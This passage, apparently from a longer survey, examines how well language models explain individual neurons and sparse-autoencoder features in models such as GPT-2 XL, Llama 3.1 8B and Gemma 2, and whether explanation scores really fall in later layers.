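*用 AI 來解釋 AI*, a set of Taiwanese lecture slides whose title means "using AI to explain AI", gives the mean score of GPT-4's explanations as 0.15. Human-written explanations averaged 0.18. Bills and colleagues credit contractors with the human data, so this baseline reflects the work of paid annotators. A specialist who spent an afternoon on each neuron might do better.

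The difference of 0.03 is small. If GPT-4's weakness as an explainer were the main reason for the low scores, people should have scored much higher. Either most neurons have no good short description, or some other part of the method, such as a weak simulator, kept both scores low.

For some neurons, people found patterns that GPT-4 missed. GPT-4 described one neuron as responding to "words related to general concepts, titles, and partial terms", an explanation that scored 0.14. People found that the neuron responds when there is a typo earlier in the text. GPT-4 described another neuron as responding to numbers, ordinal terms and possessives, but people found that it responds when a pattern breaks. Pichat, Campoli and colleagues (2024), in *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI*, give the sequence 1, 2, 3, 5 as an example of such a break. Both neurons can be described briefly in ordinary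 words, so GPT-4's failure does not show that they are uninterpretable.

OpenAI also reports that scores improved when GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples and then revised its explanation based on the neuron's activations on them. The neurons stayed the same, so the gain came entirely from the method of explaining them.

The team used another baseline, a *token lookup table*, that needs no language model. It stores a neuron's average activation on each token and predicts that average wherever the token occurs. The table would be perfect for a neuron that responds to every "stop", but for one that responds to "stop" only after "don't", it would predict the same intermediate value every time. The team also had GPT-4 explain the table's highest entries. Atkinson and Feucht plot the three methods across layers but don't give averages.

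The table involves neither an explainer nor a simulator, so it helps show whether the difficulty comes from the subject model. If the table predicts a neuron badly, the neuron must depend on context, no matter which model writes the descriptions. A layer with many such neurons is harder for any explainer that works from a few excerpts. That would be a real property of the subject model, but a neuron can depend on context and still have a simple description, as the typo neuron does.

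### Explainer, simulator and subject, one at a time

The scaling experiments each changed the size of one of the three models. Atkinson and Feucht summarise the results:

| What changed | What stayed the same | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Explainer | Simulator and subject | Scores rose slowly with size |
| Simulator | Explainer and subject | Simulation improved with size but stayed below human level |
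| Subject | Explainer and simulator | Scores fell steeply with size |

The explainer experiment kept the neurons and the simulator the same, so the rise in scores must have come from better descriptions. Explanation scores in 2023 therefore partly measured the explainer's ability. GPT-4 was the strongest explainer in the comparison but still did worse than people, so a better explainer might have raised scores further.

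The simulator result matters for every score. If simulators were still below human level, some accurate explanations received lower scores than a careful person would have given them. Adding a constant to every score would not correct this, because a simulator may apply some explanations less accurately than others.

Scores fall as the subject model gets larger, but this may be an effect of depth rather than evidence that larger networks are less interpretable. OpenAI wrote that its "technique works poorly for larger models, possibly because later layers are harder to explain". Larger models have more layers, so low scores in later layers can bring down their average. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first 12 layers of any model average 0.30 and all layers after that average 0.10. A model with 12 layers then scores 0.30, and one with 48 layers scores 0.15, although their first 12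 layers are equally easy to describe. A fair test of size would compare layers at the same depth.

Changing one model at a time also leaves the interaction unmeasured, since a stronger explainer might have lost less on the large networks.

### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on GPT-2's neurons

Lee and colleagues came closer to a crossed comparison. They used both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as explainers for GPT-2 XL neurons, tried five prompts with each, and kept a version of GPT-3.5 as the simulator throughout. One set of neurons was random. The other, here called well-scored, was a random draw from neurons whose published explanations had scored above 0.35. Both sets had equal numbers from each of the 48 layers. Five of the authors also rated explanations of well-scored neurons on a scale from 1 to 5. In each cell, GPT-3.5's result comes before GPT-4's:

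| Prompt | Score, random neurons | Score, well-scored neurons | Human rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original list of tokens and numbers | 0.096 / 0.121 | 0.242 / 0.228 | 3.49 / 4.37 |
| Plain text, then the most active tokens | 0.125 / 0.124 | 0.293 / 0.225 | 4.31 / 4.40 |
| Active tokens in brackets | 0.113 / 0.124 | 0.260 / 0.224 | 4.05 / 4.27 |
| Brackets and a list of active tokens | 0.124 / 0.119 | 0.283 / 0.217 | 4.20 / 4.35 |
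| Brackets and a list with values | 0.109 / 0.122 | 0.279 / 0.222 | 3.84 / 4.31 |

On random neurons, GPT-4 scores 0.025 higher than GPT-3.5 with OpenAI's original prompt, but this lead disappears with the plain-text prompt. The original format takes more than twice as many tokens and breaks up the text with numbers, and GPT-3.5 seems to have handled it poorly. GPT-4's lead may therefore partly reflect skill at handling an awkward prompt rather than at spotting patterns. The same could be true of the rise in scores with explainer size in OpenAI's own experiment.

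For the well-scored neurons, GPT-3.5's explanations scored higher than GPT-4's with every prompt, by as much as 0.068, yet human raters favoured GPT-4's with every prompt. The OpenAI team also tested both models on *neuron puzzles*, artificial activation patterns built to have a known right answer, and GPT-4's explanations were closer in meaning to that answer with all five prompts. Most likely, GPT-4 wrote better explanations but the GPT-3.5 simulator predicted activations less accurately from them, perhaps because it works better with GPT-3.5's writing style.

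GPT-3.5 described 20 neurons per layer and GPT-4 only 10, so the two were not compared on exactly the same neurons. Still, the gap of 0.068 is about ten times its standard error, so the sampling of neurons is unlikely to explain it. OpenAI found that stronger explainers raise scores, but the direction of that effect can change with a different simulator.

Selecting neurons by their scores also caused a problem. Every neuron in the well-scored set had originally scored above 0.35, but when GPT-4 described them again with the original prompt, their average score was 0.228. The weaker simulator probably explains some of the drop. Luck probably explains some too, since selecting for high scores favors neurons whose text samples happened to raise their scores.

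### How scores fell with depth

The depth trend appears among the top-scoring neurons as well as in the averages. Lee and colleagues looked at the 1,000 neurons with the highest published scores, which ranged from 0.83 to 0.98, and found most of them in the first few layers, with a spike in layer 1 (the second layer, since numbering starts at 0).

The most important question here, whether stronger explainers helped early and late layers equally, remains open for this study. OpenAI reports the gain as one overall trend, as do Atkinson and Feucht. Lee and colleagues sampled every layer equally but report averages across all layers. With a stronger explainer, the gap between GPT-2's early and late layers could therefore stay the same, shrink or reverse, as in the three invented cases from earlier.

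Atkinson and Feucht describe another method, SASC, which uses a language model to summarise the short phrases that most activate a unit, generates new text from the summary, and measures how strongly the unit responds to that text. Its developers applied it, with GPT-3, to units that a relative of the sparse autoencoder had found in BERT, and the scores also worsened in later layers. So the fall isn't peculiar to GPT-4 or to correlation scoring. But because SASC works from short phrases, it is at a disadvantage with units that need a longer context, and late layers may have more of those.

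The trend is reversed in at least one image network. *CoSy* (2024) evaluated several explanation methods on ResNet18 and found that scores generally rose in later layers. The paper's expectation was that lower layers would encode lower-level concepts. Both trends could arise if a layer is easier to describe when its units match things people have words for, whatever its depth. In an image model, those would be late units that respond to whole objects, and in a language model, early units that respond to particular words.

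### From "badly explained" to "less interpretable"

Concluding from GPT-4's low scores that late neurons are less interpretable requires several assumptions, including that a low score means a poor explanation. That may not hold, because the simulator had not reached human level, and in the data from Lee and colleagues a weaker simulator gave lower scores to explanations that people rated higher. This would undermine the depth trend only if the simulator were worse at late-layer explanations in particular. That is plausible, because the simulator has to work out the context before it can predict where a context-dependent neuron is active, but nobody has shown it for this study.

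Another assumption is that if GPT-4 couldn't find an explanation, none exists. The human average gives this some support, since it is only 0.03 higher than GPT-4's. But averaging over neurons hides differences between them, and people clearly beat GPT-4 on the typo and pattern-break neurons. If late layers have more such neurons, the human advantage would be larger there. Using only the excerpts with the strongest activations also limits what an explainer can find. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) cites work showing that explanations based only on top activations are easy to manipulate, and argues for describing the whole range of activations.

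The conclusion also depends on how neurons are described. OpenAI's method describes a neuron by the text that makes it active, but some neurons in later layers are better described by the word that comes next. *We Found An Neuron in GPT-2* reports one such neuron, number 892 in layer 31, whose activation tracks whether the model is about to predict "an". Restoring that neuron's activation in a disrupted run recovered half of the model's preference for "an" over "a", about as much as restoring the whole layer. The words before "an" can be almost anything ("ate", "is", "needs"), so an explainer that looks for what the active tokens have in common will find little. Pichat and colleagues mention a similar neuron in GPT-2 XL that is active when the next word is likely to be "from".

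Bills and colleagues also experimented with next-token explanations. Such explanations support OpenAI's caution, because a neuron can score badly when it is explained by the text so far and still have a simple explanation based on the text that follows.

Even a correct next-token explanation can score poorly. In the prompt format that *大语言模型的解释* quotes, the simulator receives the tokens in order and predicts an activation for each one. GPT-4 reads from left to right, so it predicts the activation on "ate" before it reaches "an". An explanation such as "active before 'an'" therefore helps only if the simulator can guess the next word. This flaw in the scoring method should lower scores most in late layers, since they are closest to the network's prediction.

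OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that activates on full stops. It might cause later layers to capitalise the next word, or it might help count sentences. OpenAI's explanations can't distinguish between these two functions.

A commenter in *New OpenAI Paper*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, raised a different objection to describing late neurons through the input text. If each neuron performs a simple operation on two neurons in the layer below, a neuron in layer 32 looks far more complicated than one in layer 6 to anyone who starts from the raw text. But someone who already understands layer 31 has only one simple operation left to learn. On this argument, late neurons score badly because the method makes every explanation start from the raw text. Building on earlier layers instead would require a good account of each of them, which nobody had, since GPT-4's average score was only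 0.15.

### When the unit is a direction

The last assumption is that neurons are the right things to describe. Many respond to several unrelated things, so the OpenAI team also searched for *directions*, which are weighted combinations of the activations in a layer. If $x_i$ is the list of activations on token $i$ and $v$ is a list of weights, then the direction's activation is

$$a_i = v \cdot x_i$$

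The search starts with a direction $v$ whose weights are random. GPT-4 explains the direction, then uses the explanation to predict its activations, $c_i$. A program keeps these predictions fixed and adjusts $v$ to increase the correlation between $v \cdot x_i$ and $c_i$. GPT-4 then explains the adjusted direction, and the cycle repeats.

Atkinson and Feucht report that in layer 10 the resulting directions had an average top-and-random score of 0.718, while the layer's neurons averaged 0.147. The explainer, simulator and layer were the same, and only the units differed. Someone who saw only the neuron scores would therefore call layer 10 opaque, even though the direction scores suggest it is rather interpretable.

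The two numbers aren't quite comparable, though, because the neurons weren't selected for their scores, while the search keeps only directions that score well and directly adjusts their weights to match the explanation. With the predictions held fixed, adjusting $v$ is equivalent to training a linear probe, so some of the 0.718 may come from fitting the direction to GPT-4's guess. About 1.5% of neurons scored at least as high without any search. The result is good evidence that the layer contains some describable directions, but much weaker evidence about how much of the layer's activity they cover.

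It also doesn't settle the trend with depth, because one layer can't show whether late layers would gain more from a change of units than early ones. OpenAI also raised scores by training models with different activation functions, the formulas that turn a neuron's input into its output, but this changes the subject model instead of describing the existing one better.

OpenAI later moved to sparse autoencoders. *Extracting concepts from GPT-4* reports many interesting features but says many others are still hard to interpret and that "we don't have good ways to check the validity of interpretations".

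### An audit of the highest-scoring explanations

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) examined whether high-scoring explanations could be trusted. About 1,700 neurons, or 0.6% of the total, had explanations that scored 0.8 or more. OpenAI had said that, according to GPT-4, such explanations account for most of a neuron's top-activating behaviour. Huang and colleagues randomly sampled 300 of these explanations.

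In its *observational* test, the team treated an explanation as a claim that the neuron is active on everything that fits it and on nothing else. GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit each explanation and put each one into a sentence, and the team checked whether the neuron was active on those words or phrases. In a manual check, more than 95% of the sentences were valid. To find activity that the explanation missed, the team searched a large body of text for places where the neuron was active and had GPT-3.5 judge whether the explanation covered them.

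Precision was 0.64 and recall was 0.50, so the explanations missed half of the places where the neurons were active. F1, which combines the two, was 0.56, and it was zero when the team paired explanations with random neurons. GPT-4's explanations clearly contained information, but they were wrong much more often than you would expect from scores above 0.8. Within the sample, explanations with higher scores didn't tend to have higher F1 (the correlation was −0.1), though a relationship would be hard to detect because the sample only included scores between 0.8 and 1.

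The recall test may be somewhat too strict, because it counts any activation above zero, however weak, while OpenAI based its explanations on the strongest activations. An explanation could correctly describe what strongly activates a neuron and still miss much of its weaker activity.

In one error, GPT-4 described a neuron as responding to days of the week, but the neuron was also active on "Google" and "Facebook" after the word "on", and inactive on days that didn't follow "on". A better explanation would have mentioned "on". Another neuron, supposedly for small or minor changes, was about equally active on major ones. These two errors call for a better explainer. In most of the errors, however, the neuron responded to something coherent but unrelated to its explanation, which fits the view that single neurons often represent several things. Fixing those errors may require better units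 than single neurons.

Vague wording adds to the problem. More than 30% of the explanations in OpenAI's dataset contain the phrase "related to", and Huang and colleagues ask whether "pizza and related food items" includes all Italian food or only what goes on a pizza. A vague explanation's score can therefore depend on how the simulator interprets it.

The team also worked out how likely a sample is to hide an explanation's fault, as leaving out the bus-stop snippet did in the earlier example. OpenAI scored each explanation on ten excerpts, five with the neuron's strongest activations and five random ones. Take a neuron that is active only on "2000", with the explanation "the years 2000 and 2001". The explanation is wrong about half of what it names, but the score reveals this only if "2001" turns up in the sample. If a share $p$ of excerpts contain "2001", the chance that at least one of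 the five random ones does is

$$1 - (1 - p)^5 \approx 5p$$

If one excerpt in a thousand contains "2001", the mistake goes unnoticed 99.5% of the time. Half of the sentences in the audit's test would contain "2001". The problem is sampling, so a better explainer or simulator wouldn't fix it.

Huang and colleagues also tested groups of neurons with similar explanations, training a linear probe to combine their activations. F1 rose from 0.60 for one neuron to 0.73 for sixteen. But sixteen random neurons reached 0.69, so the advantage of GPT-4's choice of neurons over a random choice fell from 0.31 for one neuron to 0.04 for sixteen. As with the probes on ELMo, most of the performance can come from training the probe when it has enough inputs.

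They use an *intervention* test to check whether the network uses the concept named in the explanation. Suppose the explanation is that a neuron represents years. The team runs GPT-2 XL on "The year after 2000 is" and records the neuron's activation. It then runs the model on "The year after 2023 is" and replaces the neuron's activation with the recorded one. If the neuron represents the year, the model should answer 2001 instead of 2024.

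The team did this for groups of neurons associated with concepts such as numbers, verbs and locations, on tasks that GPT-2 XL could already do. Choosing neurons by their explanations generally worked no better than choosing them at random. Neurons with explanations about numbers did better than random ones, but far worse than neurons the team picked by directly correlating activations with the relevant words. The explanations were therefore nearly useless for choosing which neurons to change when editing a model. The team also never found a task on which changing a single neuron changed the model's behaviour, so the use of neurons as units may partly explain the poor results.

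One intervention result compares layers without using explanations. When the team replaced the activations of every neuron in a layer, the first layer had strong effects by itself, but middle and later layers had effects only when several consecutive layers were changed together. This suggests that the relevant information is more spread out later in the network, which may partly explain why late neurons are hard to describe one at a time. A stronger explainer would not change how the information is spread.

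The audit also affects how to interpret the early layers' high scores. Lee and colleagues found the top 1,000 neurons mostly in the first few layers, and Huang and colleagues drew their sample from the top 1,700, so it probably leans early too. Many of the neurons that made GPT-2's early layers look easy to explain therefore had explanations that were wrong in about a third of their predictions and missed half of the activity. The gap between early and late layers may still be real, since Huang and colleagues did not audit low-scoring neurons, and explanations of late-layer neurons might have failed even more often.

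## Llama 3.1 8B described by three explainers: does the layer trend hold?

OpenAI's evidence that scores fall with depth came from one explainer, GPT-4, and one subject model. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (2024), Choi, Huang and colleagues at the research lab Transluce described every neuron in a different model, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and released the descriptions as a public database. They also ran three explainers on the same sample of neurons from across its layers. With all three, scores fell over roughly the first third of the network and then rose again.

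### Describing 458,752 neurons

Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers of 14,336 neurons. Each neuron multiplies two weighted sums of its inputs $z$, after passing one of them through SiLU, a function that nearly blocks negative values:

$$\phi(z) = \text{SiLU}(w_1 \cdot z)\,(w_2 \cdot z)$$

The product can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and the two directions can respond to different things. One neuron, for example, is most positive on phrases such as "eastern sierra" and "east coast", and most negative on places in the Pacific Northwest. The team therefore described each direction separately, for a total of 917,504 descriptions.

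The text was a mix of chat conversations and web pages, split into separate parts for explaining and scoring. The first explainer was GPT-4o-mini, a small, cheap OpenAI model. For each neuron, it received 10 to 20 of the passages on which the neuron was most active, with the active tokens in brackets.

Simulating so many neurons with a large model would have cost too much, so the team fine-tuned a copy of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct as its own simulator. Given a description, the simulator predicts a strength from 0 to 10 for every token. The training data paired GPT-4o-mini's descriptions of about 2,000 neurons with the neurons' real activations, and a second round used only the descriptions the first simulator ranked highest. The score was the Pearson correlation between predicted and real activations over 25 passages, 20 strongly activating and 5 random. The whole run cost about $21,000, or less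 than five cents per neuron.

### Twenty-five guesses per neuron

Choi and colleagues made their explainer stronger without using a larger model, mainly by asking it many times. For each neuron they sampled $k$ descriptions, varying the passages and the worked example in the prompt, and kept the one with the highest score. This can raise the score a lot. Five descriptions of one neuron in the last layer scored 0.04, 0.28, 0.86, 0.01 and 0.08. The best one listed word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB", while the worst was about technical information and official documentation. Researchers who picked one of the five at random would have given this neuron 0.25 on average, and would probably have called it hard to interpret.

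How much extra samples help depends on how often the explainer finds the pattern. If a share $q$ of its descriptions are good, the chance of at least one good description among $k$ is

$$1 - (1 - q)^k$$

With $q = 0.2$, as for the "ab" neuron, 25 samples include a good description 99.6% of the time, but with $q = 0.02$ they include one only 40% of the time. Sampling therefore removes most of the effect of bad luck on a score, but helps much less with patterns that the explainer rarely produces.

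Averaged over 2,000 neurons, the best score followed a power law that levels off at a limit $s_\infty$:

$$s(k) = s_\infty - b\,k^{-c}$$

Choi and colleagues fitted the curve to samples up to $k = 25$, and it correctly predicted the averages up to $k = 50$. The curve's limit estimates the score this explainer would reach with unlimited attempts, which is close to what the best-reader position on interpretability requires. But they fitted the curve to neurons from all layers together. Fitting it layer by layer would show whether scores for early and late layers level off at different values, which a plot of best-of-25 scores can't show.

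The team also trained the explainer on its own best descriptions, a form of *distillation*. It sampled 50 descriptions for each of 2,000 neurons and fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini to write the best one directly. The team estimates that the original model would need 150 samples to match the distilled model with 50. For each neuron, the public database contains the best of 25 descriptions from the distilled model. The team then trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct as a third explainer on the database descriptions of 8,000 neurons, and it scored slightly higher than the distilled GPT-4o-mini.

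Keeping the highest of 25 scores exaggerates quality somewhat, because the winning description may have happened to suit the passages used for scoring. The team rescored the winners for 100 neurons on fresh passages, and the scores differed by only 0.04 on average. A harder problem is that the simulator and the distilled explainers may have adapted to each other in ways that raise scores without making the descriptions clearer. The simulator learned from GPT-4o-mini's descriptions, and the distilled explainers learned from descriptions that a simulator had picked. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that a fine-tuned simulator can learn links between wording and activations that people couldn't follow.

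### The human expert

A comparison with a person provides one check on this. Four people wrote trial descriptions, and the one whose descriptions consistently scored higher, a study author, then described 100 random neurons in six hours. This expert could test each description on the simulator and revise it, and made about three attempts per neuron.

| Simulator | Distilled GPT-4o-mini | Human expert | Neurons where the model scored higher |
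|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Llama 8B | 0.61 | 0.55 | 75 of 100 |
| Llama 70B, prompted only | 0.38 | 0.34 | 65 of 100 |

The model still leads with the 70-billion-parameter simulator, which wasn't trained on GPT-4o-mini's descriptions, but by less. Its lead may come more from extra attempts than from insight, since it had 25 attempts per neuron and the expert had three.

Replacing the simulator changed the scores far more than replacing the human explainer with a model did. With a different simulator, the score for the same automated descriptions dropped from 0.61 to 0.38. The gap between 0.61 and the 0.15 that GPT-4's explanations averaged on GPT-2 XL therefore doesn't show that Llama's neurons are four times as interpretable.

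The expert's scores correlated with GPT-4o-mini's across neurons, so some neurons seem to be hard for both to explain. This is some evidence for a real feature effect that isn't specific to GPT-4o-mini. It doesn't show a trend across layers, because 100 neurons over 32 layers is only about three per layer.

### A dip at layer 11

The mean score over all neurons fell from layer 1 to layer 11 and then rose, so the least describable layer in this model is about a third of the way up. A researcher who compared only layers 11 and 31 would conclude that later layers are *more* interpretable.

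In layers 14 to 18 and in layers 30 and 31, the neurons' scores form two clusters instead of one. A layer's mean score can therefore rise because more of its neurons are in the high-scoring cluster, even if the rest are no easier to explain.

To test whether the curve depended on the explainer, the team had the original GPT-4o-mini, the distilled GPT-4o-mini and the distilled Llama each describe the same 2,000 random neurons. In this crossed comparison, all three curves had a similar shape. The result resembles the invented case in which a better explainer raises all layers' scores together and the gap between layers remains.

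This comparison is a weak test, though, because the three explainers are closely related. The distilled GPT-4o-mini was trained on the original's best descriptions, and the Llama explainer was trained on the distilled GPT-4o-mini's. If the original rarely finds the pattern in some kind of layer-11 neuron, the other two had few good examples to learn from, and all three would share the weakness. They are also close in ability. The first distillation helped about as much as tripling the number of samples, and the second added much less. The comparison can rule out that a modestly better explainer would remove the dip, but not that a far more capable one would.

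All three curves also relied on the same simulator. If it predicts badly from descriptions that mention context, scores will dip in layers with many context-dependent neurons, whichever explainer describes them. Scoring the same descriptions layer by layer with the prompted 70-billion-parameter model would be a simple test of this.

The study also cannot show why GPT-2 XL's scores kept falling through the upper layers while Llama's recovered. The two studies differed in subject model, type of neuron, text, prompt, number of attempts and simulator. Choi and colleagues tested the effect of the prompt by returning to OpenAI's format of tokens and numbers. Scores dropped but still exceeded OpenAI's average, so the prompt explains only part of the difference between the studies' scores.

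### Networks where scores fall, and networks where they don't

"Later layers are less interpretable" means that scores fall with depth, at least in some networks. It also implies that they would fall whichever explainer a researcher used and whatever kind of description the explainer wrote. Each of these three claims needs different evidence.

There is good evidence of a fall in some networks besides GPT-2 XL. One is BERT, where scores from the method SASC worsened with depth. Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining black box text modules in natural language with language models*, computed these scores without a simulator. GPT-3 writes ten sentences that fit a description and ten that don't, and the score is the difference in the unit's average response, measured in standard deviations of its response $f$ to ordinary text:

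$$\text{score} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[f(\text{Text}^+)\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[f(\text{Text}^-)\right]}{\sigma_f}$$

BERT's layers averaged 1.77. The team also used SASC on models that predict activity in small regions of a person's brain as they listen to stories. These models averaged 1.27, slightly below BERT's early layers and slightly above its final ones.

Dividing by $\sigma_f$ makes layers harder to compare. If a unit is either off or on with strength 1, and its description is perfect, the numerator is 1. The unit then scores about 10 if it is on for 1% of texts ($\sigma_f \approx 0.1$), but only 2 if it is on for half of them ($\sigma_f = 0.5$). A layer whose units are active more often will therefore score lower even if its descriptions are just as good, which could account for part of BERT's decline.

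*Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) also reports lower scores in deeper layers, in this case for Pythia-160M, a small open model. Scores fell for both of the methods it compared for breaking up attention, the part of a layer that moves information between tokens. The paper suggests that later units may respond to more unrelated things, or that automated interpretability may be bad at patterns that span long stretches of text. The scores alone can't be used to determine whether the decline reflects a property of Pythia, as in the first explanation, or a flaw in the measurement, as in the second.

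Early layers are easy to explain partly because of the subject model itself. EleutherAI looked for GPT-2 features that respond to particular tokens regardless of context. It placed each such token among 19 random ones and checked whether the feature was still active. A substantial share of early-layer features passed. The test used no explainer, and features of this kind are about the easiest to describe.

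*Semantic Regexes* adds evidence about later layers. In it, GPT-4o-mini described 1,000 features per layer in GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B, using a formal language with three basic elements: an exact string, a word in all its forms, and a field of meaning such as colours. These elements can combine, for example into "a political title followed by a last name". Descriptions of features in later layers used more elements, and more of those elements were fields of meaning. If late features really take more words to describe, an explainer limited to a short phrase will do worse on them.

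However, a long description can also be a sign of a confused explainer. In one of the paper's examples, a feature mixed many concepts, and the explainer strung together "by", an opening bracket, "last", "then" and more. Descriptions could get longer with depth because of richer concepts, more mixed features, or GPT-4o-mini finding the pattern less often.

In other networks there is no such fall. Paulo and colleagues scored about 300 SAE features per layer in Gemma 2 9B, with a 70-billion-parameter Llama as both explainer and scorer. The earliest layers scored lowest, and scores stayed flat after the first few layers. Some of the layer-0 features they print have very loose descriptions, such as "various nouns denoting sports, social groups, and objects", which scored 0.70 on detection and 0.57 on fuzzing. A layer-5 feature for feminine pronouns and nouns scored 0.95 and 0.88. In *CE-Bench*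 (2025), a benchmark that scores SAE features by how they respond to contrasting texts, layers 10 and 15 scored highest of the six layers tested between 0 and 25.

So the claim holds for GPT-2 XL, BERT and Pythia-160M, but not for language models in general. Model size is one possible explanation, since the larger Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B don't show the fall, but the studies also differ in their units, text and explainers. Running a current explainer on GPT-2 XL's neurons would be an easy way to narrow this down.

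### Whether the fall depends on the explainer

With all three related explainers, scores for Llama 3.1 8B dipped instead of continuing to fall with depth. Scores do keep falling in GPT-2 XL and BERT, but the published curves come from one explainer each, GPT-4 for GPT-2 XL and GPT-3 for BERT. The claim that scores fall with depth came from these two networks, and neither has a comparison across explainers.

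Comparisons that pool the layers give some idea of how much a change of explainer could matter. Paulo and colleagues gave SAE features to two sizes of Llama, to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and to a person, with the 70-billion-parameter Llama as scorer. These are the median scores:

| Explainer | Fuzzing | Detection | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random description | 0.51 | 0.51 | −0.02 |
| Llama 8B | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.26 |
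| Llama 70B | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.29 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| Human | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.36 |

Replacing the small Llama explainer with the large one raised the fuzzing score by 0.06. Switching from the large Llama to Claude brought no further gain, and Paulo and colleagues conclude that the benefit of a larger explainer tends to level off. They caution that they had tuned the prompt for the large Llama, so Claude might do better with a prompt tuned for it.

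The simulation scores suggest that the levelling off may come from the scoring method. On simulation, the person scores 0.06 higher than Claude, twice the gap between the smallest and largest Llama, but the two are level on fuzzing and detection. Fuzzing and detection use only yes-or-no answers, so they may be too coarse to measure what the person's descriptions added. The human and simulation figures come from only 100 features, but the middle halves of Claude's and the person's simulation scores barely touch (0.28 to 0.32 for Claude, 0.32 to 0.39 for the person). Making Claude the scorer also raised the median simulation score from 0.29 to 0.33, a larger increase than making Claude the explainer did.

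Singh and colleagues also varied the explainer, using 54 artificial units with known correct descriptions. SASC recovered 88% of the descriptions when GPT-3 summarised the phrases and 87% when a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 did. But each unit responded to a single theme, such as mathematics or sport, so the result is weak evidence about a late layer full of context-dependent units.

None of these comparisons breaks the results down by layer. An average gain of zero could mean that Claude matches the large Llama everywhere, or that it gains on some layers and loses on others. So it remains unknown whether GPT-2 XL's fall would appear under every explainer. Llama 3.1 8B gives a reason to expect that a slightly better explainer wouldn't change the shape, and no reason to expect the same of a much better one. (Whether explainers agree about individual features within a layer is a separate matter.)

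### Describing a feature by the words it promotes

All the descriptions so far are of the text that activates a unit. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) also describes features by their effect on the subject model's output. In one example, a feature is active on text about business and competition and makes the model more likely to produce words about war. Both descriptions are needed to see that the feature promotes phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

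They used two methods. *VocabProj* takes the feature's direction $v_f$ and multiplies it by $W_U$, the matrix that a language model uses in its very last step to give each token in its vocabulary a score:

$$w = W_U\,\text{LayerNorm}(v_f)$$

LayerNorm rescales the numbers as the model would. The explainer, GPT-4o-mini, then receives the 50 tokens with the highest scores in $w$ and the 50 with the lowest, and writes a description. *TokenChange* amplifies the feature while the model reads 32 random passages, and gives the explainer the tokens whose scores changed most.

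The team tested each description in two ways. In the input test, another model writes five sentences that should activate the feature and five that shouldn't, and the description passes if average activation is higher on the first five. In the output test, the subject model writes text with the feature amplified, then with each of two random features amplified. A judge model has to pick which of the three sets of text matches the description, so guessing would succeed a third of the time. The percentages of descriptions that passed, averaged over layers, include these:

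| SAE features | Test | Activating text | VocabProj | TokenChange |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, neuron layers | Input | 56.4 | 20.2 | 25.4 |
| | Output | 49.6 | 48.2 | 53.1 |
| GPT-2 small, neuron layers | Input | 39.7 | 6.3 | 6.1 |
| | Output | 34.0 | 38.3 | 36.5 |
| GPT-2 small, residual stream | Input | 44.4 | 23.7 | 25.4 |
| | Output | 44.1 | 42.8 | 43.4 |

The residual stream is the running total that every layer reads from and adds to. Descriptions based on activating text did much better than output-based ones on the input test. On the output test the differences here were small, and for GPT-2's residual stream the text-based descriptions did as well as the others. Output-based descriptions did better on Gemma 2 2B's residual stream, where VocabProj passed 56.5% of the time and text-based descriptions 49.2%. The descriptions by Choi and colleagues did best on the input test,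 with 89.8%, but did worse than the output-based methods on the output test. Twenty-five attempts had made them better at predicting activations but not effects. Combining text-based and output-based information usually gave the best results on both tests.

The relation to depth changes with output-based descriptions. VocabProj does badly on the output test in early layers and gradually improves, largely because it treats a feature as if it fed directly into the model's last step. That is nearly true in late layers but quite false in early ones, where dozens of later layers still transform the feature. The low early scores are therefore partly a limitation of the method, just as low late scores may be a limitation of describing features by their activating text.

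Features that text-based descriptions miss are a better test of whether these descriptions help explain late features. EleutherAI gives an example from near the end of a circuit in a Pythia model. From the text that activated the feature, the explainer could only describe it as "various function words and punctuation marks". When the explainer also received the tokens the feature promotes, such as "her", "she" and "herself", it correctly described the feature as one for female pronouns.

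Paulo and colleagues measured this on a larger scale with *intervention scoring*. They generated text from the subject model with a feature amplified and without, then asked how much likelier the description $z$ became for a scorer that read the amplified text $i$ instead of the normal text $g$:

$$S = \mathbb{E}\left[\log p(z \mid i)\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[\log p(z \mid g)\right]$$

The team set the strength of each intervention so that all of them disturbed the model's predictions by the same amount, since a strong enough intervention makes any feature's effect obvious. In Gemma 2 9B, intervention scores were higher in later layers. Nobody could describe the effects of random directions, even in late layers, so being close to the output isn't enough to produce this trend.

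In layer 32 of 42, features with low fuzzing scores tended to have slightly higher intervention scores, as one would expect if some late features are hard to explain only when the explainer works from activating text. The relationship was weak, however, and nearly absent in layer 41. In early layers, almost all features had low intervention scores, so the output-based approach helped little there.

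*From Input to Output* (2026) shows that even this advantage of late layers depends on the explainer. It used an agent that revises its explanations over several rounds. Before revision, output scores averaged 0.230 in layer 0 and 0.468 in layer 24. After revision, they averaged 0.682 and 0.697, so the gap shrank from 0.238 to 0.015. If the scale ends at 1, a ceiling alone doesn't explain this, because revision removed almost 60% of layer 0's shortfall and only a little over 40% of layer 24's. The better explanation procedure helped the early layer much more, since that layer was the harder one to explain on the output side. The studies of activating text never measured this kind of interaction between procedure and layer.

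Other methods of reading a network also give conflicting results about depth. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) tested several of them on versions of OLMo, a 16-layer open model, that the researchers had trained to have unusual traits, such as ones involving Italian food or military submarines. The logit lens, which applies the model's last step to activations from an earlier layer much as VocabProj does to a feature, revealed almost nothing at layer 7 and worked far better at layers 14 and 15. Amplifying a direction and reading the resulting text worked better at the middle layer for the Italian food trait and at later layers for the submarine trait. Explainers that read activations directly showed no consistent trend across layers.

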